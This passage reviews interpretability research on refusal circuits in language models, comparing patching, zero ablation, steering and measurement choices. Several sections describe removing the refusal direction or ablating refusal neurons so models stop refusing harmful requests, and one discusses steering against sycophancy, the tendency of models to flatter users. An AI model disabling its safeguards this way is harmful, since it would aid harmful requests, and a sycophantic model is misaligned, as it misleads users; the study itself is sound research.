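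The difference was larger in written replies. With only the two-stage circuit clean, the model refused 90.63% of the prompts, compared with 51.56% for the direct circuit. These figures need a baseline, because in this experiment the model refused 98.44% of the prompts normally and still refused 31.25% with the direction removed everywhere. Measured from that baseline, the two-stage circuit retained

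$$\frac{90.63 - 31.25}{98.44 - 31.25} \approx 0.88$$

of the refusal that the corrupted run had lost. The direct circuit retained 0.30.

Ablation would not have distinguished the two circuits, as the test that keeps the circuit and corrupts the rest does. Refusal fell to 3.13% without the two-stage circuit and to 6.25% without the direct one, so both look necessary. Both rates are also well below the corrupted run's 31.25%, which suggests that mixing clean and corrupted activations may itself do some damage.

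The 31.25% figure is puzzling, since removing the direction everywhere left only 6.3% of refusals in the earlier experiment. Comparing results within each experiment is safer than comparing them across experiments.

The result shows that dividing the search at a known direction can give a smaller description of the same effect. However, the two-stage circuit had an advantage, because the researchers already knew which direction mattered and defined the corrupted run by removing it. They also passed the whole state at layer 15 from the first stage to the second, so the result does not show that the coordinate alone connects the stages. It also does not show whether the smaller description is closer to how the model normally refuses.

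### A circuit that carries an artificial push

The study's main distinction is between the circuit that produces a behaviour and the circuit that carries the effect of steering. Steering can produce the same behaviour through a different circuit, so tracing its effect does not reveal how the model usually produces that behaviour.

To find a transmission circuit, the researchers steered the model away from refusal at layer 15 throughout the prompt and the reply. The steered run is the clean run because it shows the effect under study, and the unsteered run is the corrupted one. A graph of 8,000 edges, 4.12% of those available after layer 15, had an $F$ of 87.05% and an $N$ of 99.69%.

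They tested it on replies to 64 new prompts, along with a random graph of the same size:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.44% |
| Full steering | 3.13% |
| Steering only through the 8,000 edges | 9.38% |
| Steering only through the random graph | 98.44% |
| Steering with the 8,000 edges ablated | 98.44% |
| Steering with the random graph ablated | 7.81% |

The graph carries 93.4% of the steering effect, and ablating it blocks the effect completely. This is strong evidence about steering, with one weakness, which is that the researchers searched for the graph using only prompts on which steering had worked.

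None of these conditions tests natural refusal. In the fifth row, "ablated" means that the 8,000 edges keep their unsteered activations. Refusal returns to 98.44% because these edges no longer carry the steering effect, but they may or may not have helped produce refusal before steering. The researchers therefore describe the graph as a route for this intervention and do not claim it is the circuit for natural refusal.

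### The weaker result for sycophancy

In the same study, steering and natural behaviour clearly differ for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The researchers gave the model pairs of instructions, one encouraging sycophancy and one discouraging it, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

Steering against sycophancy at layer 20 lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. A graph of 2,998 edges carried almost all of the effect. The score was 39.4 when steering could pass only through this graph, and 80.0 when it could pass through everything except the graph. The steering results alone would suggest that sycophancy has an even more compact circuit than refusal.

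The direction steers the model effectively but carries less than a third of the natural effect of sycophantic instructions. The researchers took runs with the sycophantic instruction and replaced the coordinate along this direction at layer 20 with its value under the opposite instruction. This removed 29.73% of the difference that the instructions made to the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except the coordinate removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.80%.

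The circuits were also larger. The researchers searched for edges that explain the difference between the two instructions, without using a steering vector. A graph of 9,776 edges had an $N$ of 101.1% but an $F$ of 16.9%. Ablating this graph removed the sycophancy, but keeping only this graph did not preserve it. The minimum rule in the toy model would produce the same pattern. Even with 99,979 edges, $F$ reached only 76.8%.

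The researchers tested the two traits differently, however. For sycophancy, they compared natural instructions. For refusal, they always compared the model with a version of itself that lacked the refusal direction, not with its own run on a harmless prompt. They also ran a sycophancy test closer to the refusal one, in which they corrupted only the coordinate for sycophancy. In that test, a connected graph needed 16,451 edges to reach the 85% target for one direction, and 14,656 edges were not enough to reach it for the other. Refusal needed no more than 699. This supports the claim that refusal is more compact, but a natural comparison might still reveal a much larger refusal circuit.

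### Patching across a whole reply

Most circuit studies examine a single next token, but a refusal spans a whole reply. Whole replies are harder to compare because steered and unsteered replies soon diverge, so the tenth word of one no longer corresponds to the tenth word of the other.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* deals with this by giving the steered and unsteered models the same text. The researchers first generate a reply with steering. At each position, they give both versions of the model the reply so far and compare their most likely next tokens. They skip positions where the tokens match. At the rest, they use EAP-IG to score how much each edge moves the prediction from the unsteered token to the steered one, then average the scores over positions and replies. They repeat the procedure with unsteered replies, and with steering towards refusal on harmless prompts as well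 as away from it on harmful ones. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* later used this method for its transmission circuits.

In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, between 8% and 11% of the edges from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The remaining edges recovered almost nothing by themselves.

The researchers then compared three ways of obtaining a steering vector in the Gemma and Llama models. They computed one vector as the usual difference of means and trained the other two, one to make the desired replies more likely and the other to make the model prefer them to undesired replies. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but any two of their circuits shared roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's edges. Each vector's circuit also carried most of the effect of the other two vectors, while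 random circuits twice as large carried less than 10%.

This agreement is the best argument that steering is related to natural refusal. If three different steering vectors affect the reply through the same route, the later layers may have one general route to refusal, and harmful prompts may trigger refusal through it too. But the three vectors were less independent than they seem. All were added at the same layer, and the researchers trained the second and third using examples of the model complying with harmful requests, which they obtained by steering it with the first. The comparison of circuits included no harmful prompts without steering, so a route specific to steering would have produced the same agreement.

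### Freezing the attention patterns

An attention head's attention scores determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value vectors determine what it copies from them. To separate these two effects, the researchers steered the models while fixing all attention scores at their levels without steering. In other runs, they fixed the value vectors instead.

Freezing the attention scores reduced steering performance by an average of 8.83%, while freezing the values reduced it by 64.00%. The reduction from freezing the scores was 3% when the researchers steered Gemma towards refusal on harmless prompts and 15% when they steered Llama away from refusal on harmful prompts. Still, steering mostly changes what the heads copy and has little effect on which tokens they attend to.

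Attention patterns may still matter a great deal for natural refusal. When a user asks about a bomb, attention heads have to carry information from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, and Chu and colleagues' detection heads shift their attention in this way. Steering adds the same vector at every position, so the information is already wherever a later component might need it. Dependence on attention patterns may therefore be one of the largest differences between steering and natural refusal. A corresponding test of natural refusal would freeze the attention scores on a harmful prompt at their values on a matched harmless one.

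### What steering can show about natural refusal

The size of the steering vector also matters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined two vectors unrelated to refusal in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* One changed verbs to the past tense and the other translated into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the change in activation that a suitable prompt normally causes. When scaled down to that natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of patching natural activations into all the remaining layers. Patching the natural activation into the steering layer alone also had almost no effect.

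This objection applies less to refusal steering when the vector is the difference of means at its original length, as in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, although adding it at every position is still unnatural. The length of the trained vectors is not constrained by natural activations.

Patching has a related problem. The activations come from real runs, but a run with one circuit clean and everything else corrupted combines activations that may never otherwise occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move a model away from its normal activations. It constructed examples in which this change activates a hidden pathway and the result still seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice, according to a review in *Right Answer,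 Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

Steering can show that later layers turn activation along the refusal direction into refusals. Together with the ablation results, this is good evidence that the direction contributes to natural refusal in many models, but much weaker evidence about which heads and edges are responsible.

The edges in a steering circuit are reasonable candidates for the circuit that produces refusal without steering. To test them, researchers could run the unsteered model on harmful prompts and replace these edges' activations with those from matched harmless prompts. If refusal fell much more than it did with random edges of similar strength, the steering circuit would be at least part of the natural refusal circuit. They could then copy the same edges' activations from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones to see whether the model began to refuse.

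## How the choice of intervention changes the verdict

To remove refusal components, Herring and colleagues set neurons to zero, Chu and colleagues copied in activations from matched harmless prompts, and Arditi and colleagues projected out a direction. Their results can't be compared on a single scale, because a circuit's score depends heavily on what replaces the missing activations, and the same circuit can pass one test and fail another.

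### One circuit with many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the choice of intervention can change the verdict on a circuit. They re-examined Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when Wang's team replaced the other heads' outputs with averages.

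Miller and colleagues varied the test while keeping the circuit the same. Replacing single connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which replaces single connections and follows the circuit's token positions, had a median score well over 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement came from one other prompt instead of an average, or when it covered every token position. Scores were also higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first.

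The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores, because the ratio can be very large on a prompt where the model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%, while dividing first gives the average of 75% and 500%, or 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

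Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two were the same. They argue that a circuit defined by its connections should be tested on those connections, but that many other choices have no single right answer, because each option defines a different task for the circuit.

### What each replacement removes

Suppose a component's activation has two parts. The first is 4 on every prompt in chat format, and later layers can't produce a reply without it. The second is 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The table shows what happens to this activation on a harmful prompt.

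| Replacement | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over harmful prompts | 4 | 3 |
| Average over harmless prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Average over equal numbers of both | 4 | 1.5 |
| Activation from another harmful prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Activation from the matched harmless prompt | 4 | 0 |

Setting a component's activation to zero removes everything it contributes, including what it contributes on every prompt. Replacing the activation with its average over a set of prompts removes only what varies within that set. Resampling, which copies the activation from another prompt in the set, also preserves whatever all the prompts share. The choice of set therefore matters as much as the choice between averaging and resampling. An average over harmful prompts would leave refusal intact however important the component was. An average over ordinary web text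 would also change what the component contributes on every chat prompt, because most web text isn't in chat format.

A replacement from a matched corrupted run is the most selective, because it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

Each replacement can also push the network outside its normal range. In the example, the first part never drops to 0 in a chat, so later layers were never trained to handle that value. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem with another method, adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Averages usually stay closer to normal activations, but no actual prompt produces the value 1.5 in the table. A resampled activation comes from a real prompt, but it may clash with the rest of the run, for example if one head signals "pie" while every other component is processing "bomb".

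### Parts that stay the same in both prompts

Miller and colleagues showed the difference between zeroing and resampling in tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuit is known. One transformer outputs, at each position, the share of preceding characters that are "x". This calculation requires the position, which one connection supplies. Position doesn't vary between inputs, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing destroys the information, and the transformer fails.

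An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model. The algorithms used or approximated resampling, but the study compared their results with the circuit needed under zeroing, and they appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling, and ran all three algorithms on individual connections, each one recovered that circuit perfectly.

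In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other unit at its average activation over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

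One task is to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has a "quote detector", which is positive for both single and double opening quotes, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and the classifier to select the matching closing quote.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the type of quote. Patching between them reverses the classifier but hardly changes the detector, so a researcher who relied on patching could easily leave the detector out of the circuit. Freezing the detector at its average over the training text, where most tokens aren't opening quotes, would show that the model needs it. Patching correctly indicates that the detector doesn't mediate the choice between the two marks, but it gives an incomplete account of how the model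 closes a string. Similarly, a head that locates the user's request may behave the same way whether the request is about a bomb or a pie, and patching between those prompts would miss it.

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary. The model still performs well when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and much worse when they ablate the circuit. These tests are weaker than causal scrubbing because they don't check the explanation of what each part does. To scrub the string circuit, a researcher would replace the detector's activation with its activation on an opening quote in an unrelated program, and check that the model still closed the string correctly. The units outside the circuit also still supply their average outputs, so the 12 nodes in this circuit are sufficient only together with those constants.

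The researchers checked their descriptions by patching individual nodes by hand. In another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, they found that the model averages a signal over the whole context. They predicted that long lists would dilute the signal, and the complete, unmodified model did make mistakes on long lists. This result is valuable because it doesn't depend on any replacement value.

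### A refusal circuit that favours compliance

For refusal, the sharpest disagreement between two tests comes from Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They built CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, and tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They measured refusal as the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes", which is simpler than declining in a written reply. They ranked the model's 364 attention heads and MLP layers with EAP-IG and kept 256 of them.

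When the rest of the model was given its activations from the paired harmless requests, the circuit recovered 0.854 of the gap between harmful and harmless requests, 1.71 times the score of random sets of the same size. Setting the other 108 components to zero instead gave a score of −2.61, which means the result fell below the harmless baseline by 2.61 times the gap. On harmful requests, the isolated circuit's logit for "Yes" was 1.55 higher than its logit for "No".

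It would be a mistake to conclude that the circuit secretly promotes compliance. Suppose the circuit contributes −1 to the measure on harmful requests and −2 on harmless ones, while the other components contribute 3 on every request. The full model then scores 2 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. Patching the other components changes nothing, because they contribute 3 either way, so $F$ is 1. Setting them to zero leaves only the circuit's −1, and the score becomes

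$$\frac{-1 - 1}{2 - 1} = -2$$

Both results are correct. The circuit accounts for the whole difference in output between harmful and harmless requests, but the other components push the output towards "No" by the same amount for both, and the answer flips without that push.

This may explain the real reversal, or the model may not work properly without 108 of its components. Running the isolated circuit on harmless requests would help distinguish the two explanations. In the made-up case, the circuit would score −2 on those requests, so the original difference of 1 would remain. Replacing the 108 components with averages would also help, because averages preserve constant contributions.

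Seth and colleagues rightly conclude that finding the components behind a safety behaviour is different from preserving the behaviour when the rest of the model is removed. Their result is preliminary because it comes from one model and one random seed. The circuit also contains 70% of the components, so even with a score of 0.854 it does little to localise refusal.

Many studies clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, which would have turned −2.61 into 0. A reader would then have concluded that the isolated circuit behaves as the model does on harmless requests, when it had moved far past that point. Clipping each prompt's score before averaging can mislead even more. If two prompts score 1 and two score −2, the average is −0.5, but clipping first raises it to 0.5, which looks like a partial success.

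Reversals aren't peculiar to refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit for the name-completion task scored 0.893 under patching and −0.35 under zero ablation. The two tests can also rank search methods differently. Seth and colleagues applied six methods to the same task in GPT-2 small:

| Search method | Patching | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 |
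| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 |

EAP-GP ties for first under patching but comes fifth under zero ablation. CD-T comes first under zero ablation, although none of its top-ranked components is among the heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

The better test depends on what the researcher wants to do with the circuit. In a separate experiment, Seth and colleagues used several importance rankings to decide which parts of a model to store at higher precision while compressing the rest. The zero-ablation score predicted how much accuracy the model retained (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the patching score did not (0.23, which could easily be chance). They suggest that compression errors resemble the effect of removing a component more than the effect of swapping its activation.

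### Where zero lies on the refusal direction

Projecting out the refusal direction is also a zero ablation, applied to a single coordinate of the residual stream. It assumes that a coordinate of zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that refusal is affine rather than linear. An affine function can have a constant term, so it need not be zero at the origin. They reason that typical activations are often far from the origin and that nothing guarantees the origin corresponds to an ordinary harmless prompt.

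Suppose the coordinate averages 9 on harmful prompts and 5 on harmless ones. Setting it to zero on a harmful prompt lowers it by 9 on average, more than twice the distance to the harmless average, and leaves it at a value that neither kind of prompt produces. If the averages are 2 and −2 instead, zero is only halfway to the harmless average, and the intervention may understate how much refusal depends on the direction.

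Their alternative removes the coordinate and then restores its average value on harmless prompts:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot \mu)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the mean activation on harmless prompts. In the first example, the coordinate becomes 5 instead of 0. This comes much closer to answering the mediation analysis question of what the model would do if the mediator had the value it takes without the cause.

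Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. Plain projection and the corrected version differed most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain projection made it write nonsense, while the corrected version left its text coherent. A test that counted only refusals would have scored the nonsense as a successful ablation. In Llama 3 8B, the coordinate had to be moved slightly past the harmless average before the model treated harmful and harmless requests almost alike, so some of the information about harmfulness probably lies outside this one direction.

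These results don't overturn the findings of Arditi and colleagues, who discarded any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. That filter should exclude most directions for which setting the coordinate to zero damages the model. The same issue affects the faithfulness score $F$. The study that split Qwen2.5-7B at layer 15 defined the zero point of $F$ with a run that removed the refusal direction. A corrupted run that set the coordinate to its average on harmless prompts would be a more natural baseline and might give different scores.

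### Gradient estimates that misrank components

The replacement value also affects how well gradients predict an intervention's effect. Attribution patching extrapolates from the slope at one point, and its leading error term grows with the square of the change in activation. In the earlier table, setting the activation to zero moves it by 5 (from 4 and 3 to 0 and 0), while using its value from the matched harmless prompt moves it by 3. If the curvature is similar in both directions, the error is almost three times as large for zero (25 versus 9).

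Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond. They ruled out a more obvious explanation, the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network's response was between 2 and 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%.

They therefore propose a reliability score that compares the missing curvature term with the estimate itself:

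$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in activation, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the gradient estimate, and $H$ describes how the slope changes. In the earlier counterexample where *a* and *b* were both 1, the score for removing *a* is 0.44, above the suggested warning level of 0.3. In the language model Pythia-410M, that level flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, but a false alarm adds little work because the researcher can patch the component and measure its effect.

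Correcting the estimates is less reliable. For the name-completion task in Llama-3.1-8B, a correction in five small steps cut the average error for the most important heads from 20% to 4%. For factual recall in the same model, it cut the error only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, a correction in one step raised the error from 22% to 47%.

### The right answer through an abnormal pathway

Even an exact patch can produce the expected output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but it doesn't affect any later component. The second would cause refusal if it rose, but it is 0 on every prompt. A researcher patches from a harmful prompt into a harmless one along the diagonal between the two coordinates. The activation moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the model refuses because the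 second coordinate has risen. The diagonal therefore seems to carry information about harmfulness to the refusal, although neither coordinate causes refusal in normal use.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Makelov and colleagues constructed a case in which patching a subspace (one or more directions in the activations) worked through a dormant parallel pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how often such illusions arise in practice. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody could tell which successful patches in a real model were abnormal.

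To test this, the 2026 study planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an unusual activation could switch them on. The researchers labelled each successful intervention by turning off the planted pathways and checking whether it still worked. The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

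Measuring how far the patched activation lies from normal ones failed to identify abnormal successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patched activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than those that succeeded genuinely, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

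A better check is to force every neuron in later layers back into the range it normally has for the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. It was between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

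Searching for a direction made the problem much worse. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways could drive neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes went through them. These pathways were easier for the search to use than the model's own mechanism.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. Standard patches included full patches and differences of means, the method behind the usual refusal direction. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on the "is" and "are" task looked suspicious when the researchers trained a direction outside the subspace that normally carries the signal.

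The low figure is reassuring only about abnormalities that push neurons outside their range. On planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the abnormal successes. The study didn't test refusal, but it suggests more caution about trained refusal vectors than about a difference of means, because training rewards any route that produces the desired reply.

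### Searching until the score looks good

Researchers often check a score while an experiment is still running, then stop if it seems settled or test more prompts if it doesn't. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't valid here because it is calculated as if the number of prompts had been chosen in advance, and each extra check gives researchers another chance to stop on a lucky result.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical tool called a confidence sequence to these experiments. It gives an interval after every prompt, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true average. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends

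$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

on either side of the average after $n$ prompts, where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total risk of error stays within 5% however often the researcher looks. With 100 prompts, the margin is 0.26. The corresponding margin for a fixed sample of 100 is 0.14.

A more elaborate version of the margin narrows when the scores vary little. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the name-completion task in GPT-2. The circuits recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the model's behaviour. After 2,000 prompts, the simple margin was about 0.07, far too wide to separate the circuits, while the elaborate one was about 0.005. Confirming that the largest circuit recovered at least 0.90 took 102 prompts with the elaborate margin and 1,875 with the simple one.

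Trying many circuits and reporting the best makes it more likely that the reported interval is wrong. With 20 independent circuits and a 95% interval for each, the probability that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of circuits, so that each of the 20 gets a 99.75% interval. Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on prompts or interventions where the circuit seems to fail. It gives these over-sampled cases less weight so that the average still describes the original population.

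The method needs scores with a known range, so Asiaee clips the recovery score to between 0 and 1. For the refusal circuit in CircuitKIT, clipping would hide the reversal, although the interval would still be valid for the clipped score. A researcher could choose a wider range, such as −3 to 3, but this would make the simple margin six times as large.

A narrow interval also applies only to the intervention used to calculate it. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee compared a simplified version with the original while swapping some internal activations between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that certifying an estimate doesn't establish that it measures the right causal quantity.

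### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a circuit's score only if the report gives enough detail to reconstruct the comparison:

- which components or connections the circuit contains, out of how many, and at which token positions
- what replaced the missing activations, and which prompts supplied the replacement
- which two runs define scores of 0 and 1, with the raw measurements for both
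- whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing, how much the score varied between prompts, and whether they clipped it
- whether the effects come from exact interventions or gradient estimates
- how many circuits and settings the researchers tried, on which prompts, and how they decided when to stop
- an uncertainty interval that allows for that search.

It also helps to report results for a second replacement value, because a disagreement between the two results can reveal a constant contribution or general damage that a single test would miss.

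In CircuitKIT, a refusal circuit of 256 of the model's 364 components recovered 0.854 of the gap between harmful and harmless requests when the other components were given their activations from paired harmless requests. The gap was measured in the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes". When the other components' activations were set to zero instead, the circuit preferred "Yes" even on harmful requests. The summary "recovers 85% of refusal" therefore leaves out too much. Both measurements come from one model with one random seed.

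## What is being measured as refusal

Seth and colleagues scored their circuit on whether the model preferred "No" to "Yes". Arditi and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases and, separately, replies that a classifier judged safe. *SafeSeek* counted harmful responses. All three describe their results as findings about refusal, but an intervention can change one of these measures without changing the others.

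### Four outcomes with one name

A study may count a model as refusing because its refusal logit gap is positive just before the reply, because the reply contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot help", because a judge (usually another language model) labels the reply non-compliant, or because the reply contains nothing harmful. All four measures agree on a plain apology. They disagree about other possible replies to the request for a bomb:

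| Reply | Positive gap | Stock phrase | Judged non-compliant | Nothing harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, no help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning that bombs are illegal, no help | Not necessarily | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apology, then working instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One word repeated fifty times | Not necessarily | No | Depends on the judge | Yes |

A component can therefore mediate one outcome and not another. Suppose ablating it turns every apology into a warning. Its necessity score $N$ is 1 if the outcome is the stock phrase, but 0 if the outcome is harmful content, because the model still gives no help.

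### How well the cheaper measures work

The logit gap takes the least compute to measure because it needs no generated text, and in unmodified models it is a reasonable guide to whether the model will refuse. *Perturbation Probing* found that the gap's sign matched the reply on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in models from three families. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the token "I" begins most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. But compliant answers often start with "The" or "To", so a gap that compares "Sorry" with "Sure" can leave out the words the model is most likely to start with.

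Longer openings don't remove the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B by the probability of the opening "I can't", which begins about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled replies. Yet this probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one only about 76% of the time.

Phrase matching misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares it with hand labels on replies to 50 harmful instructions. Phrase matching never labelled a compliant reply as a refusal, but it caught only 36% of the refusals. A guard model, which is a classifier trained to flag unsafe text, caught 84%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller difference. Phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of 401 replies, and a classifier agreed on 96.3%. The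 401 replies exclude 49 on which the human annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to classify.

Judges can read the whole reply, but their labels depend on the rules they are given. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and a request for clarification as ambiguous. A judge that could only choose "refused" or "complied" would have to label the request for clarification as one or the other.

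### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

*Perturbation Probing*, which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks published in April 2026, is unusual in measuring the same ablation both by the logit gap and by the replies. The researchers ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once in a slightly altered version that weakened the model's recognition of the harmful topic. They then ranked every MLP neuron $n$ by

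$$I_n = c_n \cdot \Delta a_n$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions, and $c_n$ is how much one unit of that activation directly adds to the gap. In Qwen3-4B, they used 16 harmful prompts and kept the top 50 of 350,208 neurons. These are the main results:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the 50 neurons | Gap falls by 64% |
| Ablate 50 random neurons in the same layers | Gap rises by 0.2% |
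| Ablate 50 neurons in early layers | Gap falls by 0.7% |
| Copy the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | Explains 89.5% of the gap |
| Copy the 50 activations from the original prompt into the altered one | Restores 107.7% of the gap |

Patching also made the model refuse all six harmless prompts the researchers tried. On 200 new harmful prompts, ablation lowered the gap by 56.6%, so the result does not depend on the prompts used to find the neurons.

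The researchers describe the restoration result as "near-complete causal closure". The overshoot also suggests that the 50 neurons don't account for the whole effect. A score above 100% can mean that components outside the circuit normally have the opposite effect, as B does in the toy rule A − 0.3B.

As with Chu and colleagues' safety neurons, the researchers selected these neurons partly for their direct effect on the outcome, which weakens the random control. Adding up the 50 neurons' direct contributions predicted the effect of the ablation with an error of only 3.7%, but the prediction covers just the scores of a few words.

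How the researchers combine those scores also matters. They usually average the logits of the refusal tokens and, separately, those of the compliance tokens. When they instead used the largest logit in each set, the same neurons on the same 16 prompts lowered the gap by 49.2% rather than 64%. When they replaced the refusal token with an entirely different one, only 30% of the top 50 neurons remained in the top 50. The choice of words therefore affects which circuit the method finds and how strong it appears.

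### What the model writes without them

The researchers next ablated the 50 neurons on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and sorted the replies into refusals, warnings without help, unclear cases and compliance. About 80% of the replies changed format, but only three counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers.

The most common change, in 296 replies, was from a refusal formula to a warning. When asked about making a bomb, the unmodified model writes that it is "unable to assist with that request" and adds that making one is illegal. Without the neurons, it skips the formula and starts by saying that making a bomb is illegal. The researchers conclude that the neurons control which template the model uses, "not whether it refuses".

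The conclusion is well supported for those 296 replies, but the 96 unclear replies are harder to interpret. Some begin as the story or article the user asked for and then change course. One opens with the title "The Climate Change Myth", as a compliant article might. On the other hand, the paper's example of a compliant reply consists mostly of a warning that the software in question is illegal. The count of three compliant replies is therefore not exact, but even if every unclear reply counted as compliance, the total would be 99 of 520, or 19%.

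Some of the labels seem to depend on wording. On seven prompts about suicide, ablation changed replies from "I am unable to provide" to "I cannot provide", and the researchers recorded a change from unclear to refusal, although both versions decline. The paper cites these cases as evidence that such prompts rely on a partly separate circuit. It has better evidence from a search on suicide-related prompts, which found a set of neurons that overlapped with the general set by only 66%.

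The researchers ablated 500 neurons, but the warnings persisted. They attribute the warnings to pre-training knowledge carried by other parts of the network. That is plausible, since the base version of Qwen2.5-7B already had a positive gap of about 4, compared with about 16 after post-training. But their method ranks only MLP neurons, so it could not identify attention heads or other routes that might produce the warnings.

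### Why twelve of fourteen prompts "flipped"

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the conclusion about templates. The unmodified model refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, and ablating the neurons flipped 12 of those 14 (86%) "to compliance", compared with 0.6% on AdvBench.

The two figures probably measure different things. The AdvBench labels include a separate class for warnings, whereas a flip is a prompt that the model refused before the ablation and "complied" with afterwards, in a reply of at most 60 tokens. If the flip count treated any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, it would include warnings. The 86% would then correspond to the roughly 80% of AdvBench replies that changed format. Differences between the prompts may also explain part of the discrepancy. Applying the AdvBench labels to full replies to the 14 prompts would settle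 the question.

The researchers did not generate replies with random neurons ablated, because they considered a flip implausible when the gap had moved by less than 1%. This is a reasonable guess, but the AdvBench results show that the gap can be only loosely connected to the content of the reply. Generating these replies as a behavioural control would have been worth the small extra effort.

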